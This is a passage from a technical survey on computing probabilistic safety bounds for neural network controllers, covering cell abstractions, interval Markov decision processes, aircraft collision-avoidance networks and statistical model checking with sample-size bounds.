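The results are maps that give a bound for each region of starting states. In one part of the pendulum's map the bound is zero, so no pattern of sticking can make the controller fail within seven steps from there. Fifty rounds of refinement lowered the bounds in many other regions and revealed new safe ones. For the cartpole, large parts of the map have bounds close to zero.

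Seven steps is very short compared with the training episodes, which ran for up to 1,000 steps. In the standard cartpole, a step lasts a fiftieth of a second, so seven steps cover about a seventh of a second. The experiments show that the method works on trained networks, but not that these controllers are safe for any useful length of time. The MDP grows quickly because each box can split into several pieces, and each piece leads to two new boxes. The boxes also tend to become too large, because a step of the pendulum turns a box into a slanted shape, and the upright box around that shape includes states that no run reaches. MOSAIC then has to follow these states too at the next step.

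### Fixed cells and the worst successor

Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, reached a 40-step horizon by dividing the whole state space into cells beforehand. Every step leads back into these cells, so their number doesn't multiply from one step to the next. A network verifier, the tool used for step-wise checks, lists the actions the network might take somewhere in each cell. Value iteration then computes a bound for every cell. Cells that overlap the unsafe set get the value 1, and the others get

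$$V(c)=\max_{a\in A_c}\;\sum_i p_i\cdot\max_{c'\in C_i(a)}V(c').$$

*A*_c is the set of actions the verifier found possible in cell *c*, *p*ᵢ is the probability of outcome *i*, and *C*ᵢ(*a*) contains every cell that outcome could lead to. The formula takes the worst action and, for each outcome, the worst successor cell.

Katz and colleagues explain this with a slippery square world that has a pit in the middle. An agent moves one unit in the direction it chooses with probability 0.7, and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. Suppose that the worst cell the agent could land in has the value 0.1 above, 0.4 to the right, 0.2 below and 0 to the left. Then

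- "up" gives 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (0.4 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.13;
- "right" gives 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.31.

If the network picks "up" at some points of the cell and "right" at others, the whole cell gets 0.31.

The bound can be too high because of the policy or the transitions. Policy error arises when a cell allows several actions. Even if the network picks "right" only in one corner, the method assigns 0.31 to every point of the cell. Transition error arises because a region of landing points usually overlaps several cells. Suppose most of the region to the right lies in cells with value 0.1, and only a sliver lies in the cell with value 0.4. Then "right" carries a risk of about 0.10 from most starting points, but the formula still uses 0.31. Both errors carry over into the values of neighbouring cells in the next round, so they accumulate over a long run.

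### Splitting only where it helps

Smaller cells reduce both errors, but making every cell small takes a lot of computation. Katz and colleagues therefore split cells adaptively before value iteration. They start with one cell that covers the whole state space, and split a cell only if the verifier finds more than one possible action in it. The resulting cells are small along the boundaries where the network switches actions and large elsewhere.

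A faster variant first queries the network at the corners of a cell. If the outputs differ, the cell must be split, so the variant skips the verifier and uses the differences to choose which variables to split along. On the aircraft problem below, this took 656 seconds, compared with 2,500 for splitting along every variable and an estimated 16,000 for a uniform grid.

This preparation addresses only policy error. During value iteration, the algorithm also splits a cell if the values of one outcome's possible successors differ by more than a threshold set by the user. In an example from the slippery world, these values range from 0.03 to 0.13, so the algorithm would split the cell if the threshold were below 0.10. It applies a similar test to the values of the different actions possible in a cell.

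### Near misses between aircraft

Katz and colleagues applied the method to networks that advise a pilot to climb, descend or do nothing when another aircraft comes close. They modelled these networks loosely on ACAS X, an international standard for collision avoidance, which looks up its advice in a large numeric table. A network can replace such a table while using a thousandth of the storage. Each network in the study has five hidden layers of 25 neurons.

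The state consists of the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. The study counts a near miss if they are also less than 100 feet apart vertically at that time. The time is the only variable that describes the horizontal geometry. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the same simplification in ACAS X, whose designers had to limit the number of variables so that the table could be computed.

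Once a second, the other aircraft accelerates upwards, downwards or not at all, each with probability one third. The pilot's own aircraft responds to advice a second late, and after any advice to manoeuvre it accelerates in the wrong direction with probability 0.2. The bounds hold only under these deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

The table shows the effect of splitting in a simplified version where the other aircraft descends at a constant 90 feet per second. The last column gives the highest upper bound on the probability of a near miss among all cells 40 seconds from the loss of horizontal separation.

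| Splitting during value iteration | Cells | Time | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| successor values differ by more than 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| successor values differ by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| successor values differ by more than 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| as above, and action values differ by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

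All five bounds are sound, but the first two are too loose to be useful. Nearly all of the improvement came from reducing transition error. Splitting cells further to reduce policy error quadrupled the run time and lowered the bound only slightly, perhaps because the preparation had already removed most of that error. Even the finest partition has only about 5% as many cells as a uniform grid of the same resolution, which would have 236 million.

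For the full model, the computation took about ten days on nine processor cores. The highest bound was 0.0605, for two aircraft descending fast with the intruder about 660 feet below. When both start in level flight, the bound is 0.0473. Katz and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations from each of various starting points. These showed the same danger zones, only slightly smaller, so the bounds don't seem very loose. A near-miss probability of up to 6% would still be alarming in service, but this bound is for the worst starting state of an encounter already under way, with a pilot who often does the opposite of what the system advises. Early runs also exposed an error in how the networks had been generated.

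*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) later checked vertical collision-avoidance networks without using probabilities. It starts from rules already proved safe and verifies that the network never breaks them. (Its tool is also named Mosaic but is unrelated to Bacci and Parker's.) It proved safety for an unlimited time in some scenarios, which no 40-step bound can do, and found regions where the network is unsafe in others. Such a yes-or-no check rejects a network for any possible collision, however unlikely, and Katz and colleagues gave this as their reason for computing probabilities.

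### The number of cells grows exponentially with dimension

With 100 intervals per variable, two variables need ten thousand cells, four need a hundred million and six need a trillion. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is exponential in the worst case and unsuitable for controllers that steer using camera images. Splitting each pixel's range into two intervals would give 2⁷⁰⁵⁶ cells for an image of 84 by 84 pixels.

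Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025), in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, proved that for deterministic systems this growth is unavoidable. They treat an abstraction as a lossy compression of the system's runs. Let *D* be the average squared distance between a real run and the furthest run that the abstraction allows from the same cell. For a system with *n* variables, the number of cells is then at least

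$$C\cdot D^{-n/2},$$

where *C* depends on *n*, the dynamics and the length of the run. Halving the distance means dividing *D* by four, which multiplies this minimum by 2ⁿ, or 16 for four variables and 128 for seven. The result covers every way of dividing up the states, including adaptive ones. However, it concerns average accuracy over the whole state space, while a safety question needs accuracy mainly near danger. Adaptive splitting can therefore still save a great deal on a particular question, as it did for the aircraft.

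Another response is to store the model more compactly. Many abstractions for noisy systems store a lowest and a highest transition probability for each pair of cells (the next section explains this type of model). With two million cells, that means trillions of pairs. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti, 2024) avoids this when the noise affects each variable independently. The probability of landing in a cell is then a product with one factor per variable, so the method stores only bounds on the factors. In the paper's largest example, with seven variables and eight intervals for each, this takes about 112 numbers per cell instead of four million. Memory fell from an estimated 70 terabytes to 2.3 gigabytes, and the computation took just under four hours. On average over the cells, the guaranteed probability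 of staying safe for ten steps was at least 0.95.

That system was linear and had no controller. On a cartpole whose dynamics were given by a neural network, the same method guaranteed an average safety probability of only 0.004, with a gap of 0.76 between the lower and upper bounds. Compact storage also does not reduce the number of cells. Halving the intervals in the seven-variable example would raise the count from 2 million to 268 million.

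Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, extended the idea to systems with unknown dynamics by using observed transitions. Their method needed up to 23 times less memory than storing every pair of cells, and it gave guarantees up to 25 percentage points higher from the same data. It also requires independent noise and a known limit on how sharply the next state can change with the current one. Their largest system has four variables.

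Network size is a separate limit. Exact computation on a finite chain only queries the network, but a cell method has to prove what the network does at every point of a cell, which gets harder as the network grows. The aircraft networks have 125 hidden neurons each, and those in the MOSAIC experiments have 192. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) puts the practical limit at hundreds of neurons for related methods that propagate sets of states through a network. It proposes having a small, verified controller follow a path suggested by a planner with millions of neurons, so that the proof doesn't need to cover the planner's weights.

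Supermartingale certificates, covered in a later section, can bound the failure probability without a finite model of the cells. However, Mathiesen and colleagues note that related functions tend to give looser bounds than abstraction does.

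## Interval Markov decision processes for random policies and random dynamics

The cell methods in the previous section need probabilities that are the same everywhere in a cell. For example, an action sticks with probability 0.2 wherever in the cell the true state lies. With a stochastic policy, however, the probability of choosing an action can vary within a cell. Suppose a cart moves 2 metres left or right at each step, and its network picks "right" with probability 0.9 at the 4-metre mark, falling evenly to 0.1 at the 6-metre mark. MOSAIC splits cells until the network picks a single action throughout each one, so it would never finish splitting the stretch between these marks. Even between 5 and 5.1 metres, the probability of "right" falls from 0.50 to 0.46.

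Continuous noise causes the same problem for a deterministic policy. If each move overshoots or falls short by a random amount, the chance of landing in a particular cell depends on where the cart started within its own cell.

An interval Markov decision process (IMDP) deals with both cases by giving each transition a range of probabilities. For the piece from 5 to 5.1 metres, the transition for "right" gets the range [0.46, 0.50], which contains the probability for every state in the piece. A model checker then computes the highest probability of failure that any values within the ranges could produce.

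### The worst distribution within the ranges

An IMDP has a finite set of states and, in each state *s*, one or more choices *j*. For every successor *s′* it gives a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *U*. The actual distribution over successors may be any member of the set

$$\Gamma(s,j)=\Bigl\{\gamma:\ L(s,j,s')\le\gamma(s')\le U(s,j,s')\ \text{for all } s',\ \ \sum_{s'}\gamma(s')=1\Bigr\}.$$

If no state has more than one choice, the model is an interval Markov chain (*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, 2026).

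Robust value iteration extends ordinary value iteration to these ranges. Failure states again keep the value 1, and for the others each round computes

$$V_k(s)=\max_j\ \max_{\gamma\in\Gamma(s,j)}\ \sum_{s'}\gamma(s')\,V_{k-1}(s').$$

The outer maximum is over the choices, which here represent the pieces of a cell, as in MOSAIC. The inner maximum is over the distributions the ranges allow, and papers in this area describe it as an adversary picking the most harmful one.

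A greedy algorithm computes the inner maximum without optimisation software. It gives every successor its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability in descending order of failure value, raising each successor as far as its upper limit. Moving probability from a safer successor to a more dangerous one always raises the sum, so no other distribution gives a larger one. For the best case, the algorithm starts with the safest successor instead.

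In the example below, the lower limits add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 to hand out.

| Successor | Range | Failure value | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | [0.2, 0.5] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | [0.3, 0.6] | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | [0.1, 0.4] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Failure probability | | | 0.29 | 0.14 |

In the worst case, 0.3 of the spare probability goes to A, which reaches its upper limit, and the remaining 0.1 goes to B. The result is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.29. Using all three upper limits at once would give 0.31, which is still an upper bound, but no real system could behave that way because the limits add up to 1.5.

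The adversary may pick a different distribution each time a run visits the same state. This suits an abstraction, because a run can return to the same cell at a different point in it. It is less obviously right when the ranges express uncertainty about a fixed probability, another use of IMDPs that a later section covers.

General-purpose tools now support interval Markov decision processes. Volk and colleagues cover these models in their Storm tutorial, and Mathiesen and colleagues also list PRISM and their own package, IntervalMDP.jl.

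### Bounding a random policy over a whole region

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) uses IMDPs to extend the pair's earlier work to stochastic policies. The environment is again a known deterministic function, and all the randomness comes from the network's choice of action. The algorithm explores regions of states as MOSAIC does, with two changes. First, it splits a region into pieces in which no action's probability varies by more than a chosen spread, such as 0.1. Second, for each piece and each action, it computes lower and upper limits on the probability that the network picks the action, and these limits become the ranges in the IMDP. If two actions lead to the same new region, the algorithm adds their limits.

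The regions are template polyhedra, shapes whose sides may face only in directions from a fixed list. With two variables *x* and *y*, the axis directions alone give rectangles, which bound *x* and *y* separately. Adding the diagonals gives octagons, which also bound *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. Octagons fit the slanted shapes that the dynamics produce more tightly than MOSAIC's boxes do.

The hard part is computing the limits, since they must hold at every point of a piece at once. Bacci and Parker express the network as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each hidden unit in their networks is a ReLU. It computes a weighted sum *y* of its inputs and outputs *z* = max(*y*, 0). With a constant *M* larger than any value in the network and a switch *d* that is either 0 or 1, the constraints

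$$0\le z-y\le M d,\qquad 0\le z\le M(1-d)$$

describe the unit exactly. If *d* is 0, they force *z* = *y* and allow this only when *y* is not negative. If *d* is 1, they force *z* = 0 and allow this only when *y* is not positive. A solver can then find the highest and lowest value of each output over the whole piece, which takes two programs per action. A network with two layers of 64 units has 128 switches and so up to 2¹²⁸ on-off patterns. Solvers rule out most of these in bulk, but the work can still grow quickly with the size of the network.

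### From outputs to probabilities

The network's raw outputs, called logits, are not yet probabilities. The softmax function turns the logits *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ into a probability for each action *j*:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{i\ne j}e^{z_i-z_j}}.$$

Softmax is not linear, so the solver cannot maximise *p*ⱼ directly. The right-hand form shows how to get a bound anyway. The probability rises with the action's own logit and falls when any other logit rises. It is therefore highest when the action's own logit is at its upper limit *u*ⱼ and all the others are at their lower limits *l*ᵢ, and lowest in the opposite case:

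$$\frac{e^{l_j}}{e^{l_j}+\sum_{i\ne j}e^{u_i}}\ \le\ p_j\ \le\ \frac{e^{u_j}}{e^{u_j}+\sum_{i\ne j}e^{l_i}}.$$

Suppose that over some piece the logit for "brake" lies between 0.5 and 1, and the logit for "accelerate" lies between −1 and 0. The probability of braking is then between 1/(1 + e^−0.5) = 0.62 and 1/(1 + e^−2) = 0.88.

The upper limit printed in the paper uses 1 − *l*ᵢ for the other actions, where the derivation requires *l*ᵢ. In this example, this gives 0.27, which is less than the smallest probability the network can assign to braking, so the printed formula cannot be an upper bound. It is presumably a misprint, but if the software contained the same error, the published bounds would not be sound.

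Even the correct limits can be loose, because "brake" may reach its highest logit at one point of the piece while "accelerate" reaches its lowest at another. With only two actions, the probability depends only on the difference between their logits. This is linear, so a single optimisation program could maximise the difference and return the exact limit.

The proof of the main theorem, which states that the IMDP's maximum is never below the true failure probability, also needs a small repair. In the printed proof, the adversary uses the upper end of every range at once, and these numbers generally add up to more than 1. The proof works if the adversary instead uses the policy's action probabilities at the true state, which lie within the ranges and add up to 1. The rest is the same induction on the number of steps as for MOSAIC.

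### Choosing where to split

To limit the number of pieces, Bacci and Parker look for the splits that reduce the spread the most. They draw 1,000 random points in a piece and query the network at each. If the sampled probabilities vary too much, the piece needs splitting, so they don't need to run the solver yet.

To place the cut, the algorithm sorts the points along each direction of the template and tries every position. It labels the points on one side 1 and those on the other side 0, then measures how well the labels match the sampled probabilities *p* by the cross-entropy

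$$H=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl[Y_i\log p_i+(1-Y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr],$$

where *Y*ᵢ is the label of point *i* and *m* the number of points. Suppose the network brakes with probability 0.9 in the left half of a piece and 0.1 in the right half. A cut in the middle gives a cross-entropy of 0.11. A cut a quarter of the way along puts a quarter of the points on the wrong side and gives 0.65. The algorithm uses the position and direction with the lowest value, and it refuses cuts that would leave a very thin slice.

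The bound holds even if sampling misses a point where the network behaves unusually, because the algorithm uses the samples only to choose where to cut. Before the algorithm accepts a piece, the solver computes limits that hold at every point in it.

### Why the best case is no lower bound

Bacci and Parker warn that replacing the inner maximum in robust value iteration with a minimum does not necessarily give a lower bound on the failure probability. Suppose a region has two pieces, and the failure probability is between 0.1 and 0.2 from the left piece and between 0.6 and 0.7 from the right. The outer maximum still selects the right piece, so the calculation returns 0.6, even though a state in the left piece may fail with probability 0.15.

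To give a true lower bound, the method would also have to take the minimum over the pieces, which is 0.1 here, and count a region as failed only if every state in it is a failure. It currently counts a region as failed if any state in it is a failure. Bacci and Parker suggest using the maximum-minimum value only as a guide to further splitting.

### A bound of 0.63 and a bound of 0 for the same policy

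The experiments used three small control problems: keeping a ball bouncing with a paddle, following a car that drives at a constant 28 metres per second without hitting it, and again controlling a pendulum. The networks had two hidden layers, with 32 units each for the ball and 64 for the other two problems. With a limit of three hours per run, the longest horizons were mostly 20 steps for the ball, 7 for the car and 6 for the pendulum.

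One option in the software saves time but reduces accuracy by reusing an earlier region when a new region lies entirely inside it. The table shows selected results.

| Problem | Shapes | Allowed spread | Reuses regions | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 20 steps | rectangles | 0.1 | yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball, 20 steps | rectangles | 0.1 | no | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball, 20 steps | octagons | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 33 |
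| Car, 7 steps | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Car, 7 steps | rectangles | 0.5 | no | 0.17 | 64 |
| Car, 7 steps | octagons | 0.5 | yes | 0.12 | 30 |
| Car, 7 steps | rectangles | 0.33 | yes | 0.084 | 85 |
| Car, 7 steps | octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum, 6 steps | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.057 | 71 |

All three rows for the ball use the same network and starting states. The analysis with octagons shows that the policy cannot fail within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 is due entirely to the rectangles. The rectangles grew until they contained most of the states the ball visits and eventually overlapped with the failure states. Someone who had run only the first configuration might have rejected a safe policy, so a high bound is a reason to try other settings before concluding that the network is unsafe. Because every sound bound holds, the lowest one found is the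 one to report.

More flexible shapes do not always help. Bacci and Parker also tried polyhedra whose directions they chose to match the boundaries in the car's policy. With region reuse and a spread of 0.33, these gave a bound of 0.47, compared with 0.084 for plain rectangles. They suspect that the polyhedra grouped large areas together and therefore reached the failure states.

The low bounds cover very little time. The car's starting states include a gap of 3 metres with the rear car driving 4 metres per second faster than the one in front. The rear car's brakes slow it by 1 metre per second each second, so the gap would have to shrink by 8 metres before the speeds matched. If the starting region really includes this state, no policy can prevent a collision, which happens within about 0.8 seconds even under full braking. The bound of 0.031 can then hold only because the seven steps end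 before the collision.

### Integrating noise over cells

With continuous noise, the ranges come from an integral. Suppose the cart starts somewhere between 4 and 5 metres and its deterministic policy moves it right by 2 metres on average, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation σ is 0.5 metres. If *m* is the average landing point, the chance of landing between *l* and *h* is

$$\Phi\Bigl(\frac{h-m}{\sigma}\Bigr)-\Phi\Bigl(\frac{l-m}{\sigma}\Bigr),$$

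where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most *x*. Depending on the starting point, *m* lies anywhere between 6 and 7 metres. The chance of landing in a cell is highest when *m* is as close as possible to the centre of that cell, and lowest when it is as far away as possible:

| Landing cell | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 6 metres | 0.02 | 0.48 |
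| 6 to 7 metres | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 7 to 8 metres | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The noise can move the state into any cell, so in principle each pair of cells needs a probability range. If the noise is independent across several variables, the probability is again a product with one such term per variable.

In *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022) apply this to systems in which a neural network gives the average next state. The network may be a learned model of a machine, either alone or combined with a neural controller into one larger network. Over each cell, they bound the network's output between two linear functions, which avoids the mixed-integer programs but is less exact. They then draw a box around the possible outputs and find the points in it closest to and furthest from each landing cell. If the noise in different variables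 is correlated, they first change coordinates to make it independent.

They aimed to find a good strategy for switching between given controllers, as in most work on IMDPs for noisy systems. The strategy chooses the action that maximises the probability of success, and the adversary chooses the distribution that minimises it. With a single fixed controller, only the adversary has a choice to make, and the same calculation checks that controller.

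Adams and colleagues start from a coarse grid and repeatedly split the cells with the highest score. The score multiplies the gap between a cell's upper and lower bounds by the total width of the ranges that lead into it, so a cell with a wide gap scores low if few runs can reach it. For a car overtaking an obstacle, with three state variables, this produced about 10,000 cells in 36 minutes. A uniform grid of the smallest cell size would have had about five times as many. Their largest system, which had five variables and networks with five layers of 100 units, needed about 15,000 cells and two hours on a laptop. For a large part of the grid, the results showed that the strategy almost always or almost never succeeds.

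Mathiesen and colleagues later tested their method on a harder case, the neural cartpole from the previous section. The network had two layers of 256 units, and the grid had 192,000 cells. Their method took 13 minutes, and the safety probability it guaranteed over ten steps averaged 0.004. The method of Adams and colleagues took almost twelve hours just to build its model, and its guaranteed probability averaged 0.000.

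The low average has at least two likely causes. Each cell spans 3.4 units of the cart's speed and of the pole's angular speed, more than ten times the typical size of the noise, so many ranges must be very wide. The grid also includes angular speeds of up to 34 radians per second, at which the pole would swing through the whole safe range in less than two steps of 0.02 seconds. No controller could keep the pole in the safe range from such states, so they lower the average. For at least one cell, the guarantee was 0.41 or more.

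### Distributions that no real run can produce

Noise often enters a system in more complicated ways than addition, and the integral may then have no convenient formula. A common solution is to divide the noise into pieces of known probability and compute the set of states the system could reach under each piece. The lower limit for a landing cell is the total probability of the pieces that certainly lead into it, and the upper limit is the total probability of the pieces that might.

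*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) shows how much information this loses. In its example, six cells lie in a row, and the noise has five pieces with probability 0.2 each. Depending on the exact starting point, the first piece leads to cell 1 or 2, the second to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to the fifth, which leads to cell 5 or 6. No piece is certain to lead to a particular cell, so the lower limit on each cell's probability is 0. The upper limit is 0.2 for the two end cells and 0.4 for the others.

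These ranges allow probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 for the first three cells and 0 for the rest. The real system cannot have these probabilities, because the last piece always leads to cell 5 or 6. If the first three cells are failures, the IMDP gives a failure probability of 1, but the true probability is at most 0.6 because two of the five pieces never lead to a failure.

Gracia and Lahijanian's alternative, the set-valued MDP, keeps the pieces separate. The system moves to a set of cells with a known probability, and the adversary only chooses a cell within that set:

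$$V_k(s)=\max_j\ \sum_c P(c)\cdot\max_{s'\in q(s,j,c)}V_{k-1}(s').$$

Here *P*(*c*) is the probability of noise piece *c*, and *q*(*s*, *j*, *c*) is the set of cells it might lead to. The formula gives exactly 0.6 in the example. It has the same form as the one Katz and colleagues used for aircraft, with pieces of continuous noise in place of the intruder's three possible accelerations. Gracia and Lahijanian proved that, for the same cells and noise pieces, the set-valued bounds are never looser than the IMDP's.

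The difference was large in the experiments. The table gives the guaranteed probability of success, averaged over 100 random starting cells, and the total computing time in minutes. The unicycle is a simple wheeled robot with three state variables. In the other problem, a fixed controller keeps four rooms at a safe temperature.

| System | Cells | Noise pieces | IMDP | Set-valued MDP | Simulated success |
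|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 27,001 | 37 | 0.048 (7 min) | 0.411 (12 min) | 0.87 and 0.91 |
| Unicycle | 27,001 | 101 | 0.479 (13 min) | 0.707 (28 min) | 0.88 and 0.91 |
| Four rooms | 20,737 | 257 | 0.857 (2 min) | 0.975 (7 min) | 1.00 and 1.00 |

Each model also produced its own controller for the unicycle, so the two simulated figures differ. In the first row, the IMDP's controller succeeded in about 87% of simulated runs, but its guaranteed success probability was below 5%, so here too nearly all of the apparent risk comes from the abstraction.

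### When finer cells do not help

*On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2026) shows that shrinking the cells does not, in general, close such a gap, although Adams and colleagues state that it does for their method. The paper proves that set-valued bounds converge to the true probability as the cells and the noise pieces shrink together, but IMDPs built from reachable sets have no such guarantee.

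A larger version of the six-cell example suggests why. It has 51 cells and 50 noise pieces, each piece still leads to one of two neighbouring cells, and the first 26 cells are failures. The true failure probability is between 0.50 and 0.52, and the set-valued MDP gives 0.52. But in the IMDP every lower limit is still 0 and almost every upper limit is twice the probability of one piece, so the adversary can still put all the probability on the failing cells, and the bound is still 1.

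The 2025 experiments show a similar pattern on a simpler unicycle with two variables. Increasing the number of cells from 2,026 to 3,601 left the average gap between the IMDP's bounds at 0.064, while the gap for the set-valued MDP fell from 0.033 to 0.027. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports lower limits of zero in a related setting, where the ranges come from sampled data and a known bound on how sharply the dynamics can change.

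The negative result applies only to this way of computing the ranges. When normally distributed noise is added to the next state, the integral gives the tightest possible range for each pair of cells, and Gracia and Lahijanian accept that such models converge. Mathiesen and colleagues saw the gap shrink on a two-variable car-parking problem with such noise, using their more compact model, which is related to the IMDP. Over 100 steps, the average gap was 0.020 with 2,500 cells and 0.0014 with 360,000 cells, though the larger model took up 59 gigabytes.

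### Random policies in noisy environments

A stochastic policy may also act in a noisy environment, which requires both kinds of range. If the policy picks action *a* with probability π(*a* | *s*), and each action leads to a normally distributed next state, the next state follows a mixture of normal distributions weighted by the action probabilities. Mathiesen and colleagues' method accepts such mixtures, including those whose weights vary with the state. It computes the worst case for each component, then the worst weights within their ranges. The limits on softmax outputs could provide these ranges.

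The paper's only test of this feature was much simpler. A system with two variables followed one of two linear rules at random, with fixed probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. With 1,600 cells, the computation took under 0.1 seconds. The guaranteed probability of reaching the goal safely within ten steps averaged 0.41, and the upper bound was 0.28 higher. For a trained stochastic policy, the limits on the weights would widen that gap.

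## Estimating the failure probability by simulation

Statistical model checking estimates the failure probability from simulated runs alone, whereas the studies of abstraction used such runs mainly to check how loose their guaranteed bounds were. For each run, a program starts the policy in a given state, draws each next state at random from the model's probabilities, and records whether the run ends in failure. The estimate is the share of runs that fail, and a statistical rule gives the number of runs needed for a stated accuracy.

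Simulation needs only a model that a computer can run. The program keeps only the current state in memory, so even models with billions of states are manageable, as D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*. As in exact computation, the program only has to query the network. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on how many variables the state has, so a policy that steers by camera needs no more runs than one that balances a pendulum, although each run takes longer. The runs are independent, so many processors can share the work.

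### Deep statistical model checking

*Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to trained networks. (Timo Gros is not the Gross of the COOL-MC studies.) The inputs are an MDP written in JANI and a trained network. At each step, the simulator passes the current state to the network, takes the action it returns, and draws the next state from the MDP's probabilities for that action. The run ends at the goal, at a failure or at a step limit. Sampling stops when a statistical test shows that there have been enough runs.

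If the network picks an unavailable action, the run moves to a "stalled" state and can no longer reach the goal. COOL-MC substitutes an available action instead, so the two tools can give different goal probabilities for the same network.

Gros and colleagues tested the idea on Racetrack, a game in which a car on a grid has to reach a goal line without hitting a wall. The state consists mainly of the car's position and velocity. Each of the nine actions changes the horizontal and vertical velocity by −1, 0 or 1. The road is slippery, so an action fails with probability 0.2 and leaves the velocity unchanged. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. In training, the reward was 100 for reaching the goal and between −20 and −50 for a crash. With larger penalties, the policies learned to stand still or drive in circles.

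For every cell of a track, the simulator estimated the probability of a crash when the car starts there at rest. The estimates were meant to have an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, and each run could last up to 10,000 steps. On the smallest track, the crash probability was mostly below 0.1. On two larger tracks, it exceeded 0.5 over substantial areas, even though the networks for those tracks had the highest training rewards.

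Further tests located specific faults:

- When actions failed half the time instead of a fifth, the network came close to the best possible goal probability only near the goal line. An exhaustive model checker supplied the optimum for comparison, so the slippery road alone could not explain the gap.
- Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, the average reward rose slightly, but in an area near the start the probability of reaching the goal fell below 0.25.
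- On a ring-shaped track, a network trained only from the starting line had learned nothing about the upper half, because its first successful run happened to take the lower route.

The group later enlarged one track until the model had almost 150 million states. The number of runs per starting cell hardly changed, but the runs became longer, so the time per cell grew roughly in line with the size of the map. Covering all the cells still took a lot of computing time, and the whole study used 158,377 processor hours, or about 18 years on a single processor.

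Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) noted in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* that deep statistical model checking treats the network as a black box but still requires a formal model of the environment. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues have since removed this requirement in *PyDSMC*. Their tool runs a policy in any simulator that uses the Gymnasium interface, the successor to OpenAI Gym, including Atari games and simulated robots. One of their agents, which had to cross a grid with moving obstacles, had an estimated collision probability close to zero but reached the goal in only 49% of runs. Its long episodes suggested that this was because it often stood still until time ran out.

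### Using the estimates during training

Training reports usually show the average reward of recent episodes. These episodes include random exploratory actions, and the policy changes while they are running. In the PyDSMC experiments, this average was mostly outside the 95% confidence interval computed from separate test runs of the same policy. It also peaked at a different time than the estimate from the test runs, so keeping the network with the highest training average would have meant missing a better one.

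*DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023) describes a way to use the estimates to guide training. At regular intervals, the program estimates the probability of reaching the goal from a set of starting states. It then starts more episodes in areas where this probability is low, or reuses the experience gathered there more often. This lets the goal probability influence training, even though it would make a poor reward because the network would receive no signal until it first reached the goal.

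A low goal probability may also mean that no policy could do well from that state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025) therefore compare each estimate with the best one seen so far from similar states, and train more where the gap is large. On one Racetrack map, their policy reached the goal with probability 0.74, compared with 0.5 for standard deep Q-learning and 0.65 for Go-Explore, which returns to rarely visited states. They accepted an error of 0.05 in the estimates during training and required 0.01 for the final evaluation. Separate final runs are important because the network with the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be one whose estimate is too high.

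In *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS*, Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues (2023) used statistical model checking to decide when a network that imitates a slower planner needs more examples. They considered accuracy on test data insufficient because a network can agree with the planner almost everywhere and still make a mistake at a crucial moment.

### How many runs an estimate needs

Let *p* be the true failure probability and *p̂* the share of failures in *k* independent runs. Each run counts as 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise. For any λ > 0, the chance that the estimate is too high by at least ε satisfies

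$$P(\hat p-p\ge\varepsilon)\;\le\;e^{-\lambda k\varepsilon}\,\bigl(E\,e^{\lambda(X-p)}\bigr)^k\;\le\;e^{-\lambda k\varepsilon+k\lambda^2/8},$$

where *X* is the result of one run. The first step is Markov's inequality, and the second uses a lemma by Hoeffding for variables between 0 and 1. The choice λ = 4ε makes the right-hand side smallest and gives e^(−2*k*ε²). Estimates that are too low have the same bound, so the total chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2e^(−2*k*ε²). Keeping this below a chosen level κ requires

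$$k\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(2/\kappa)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

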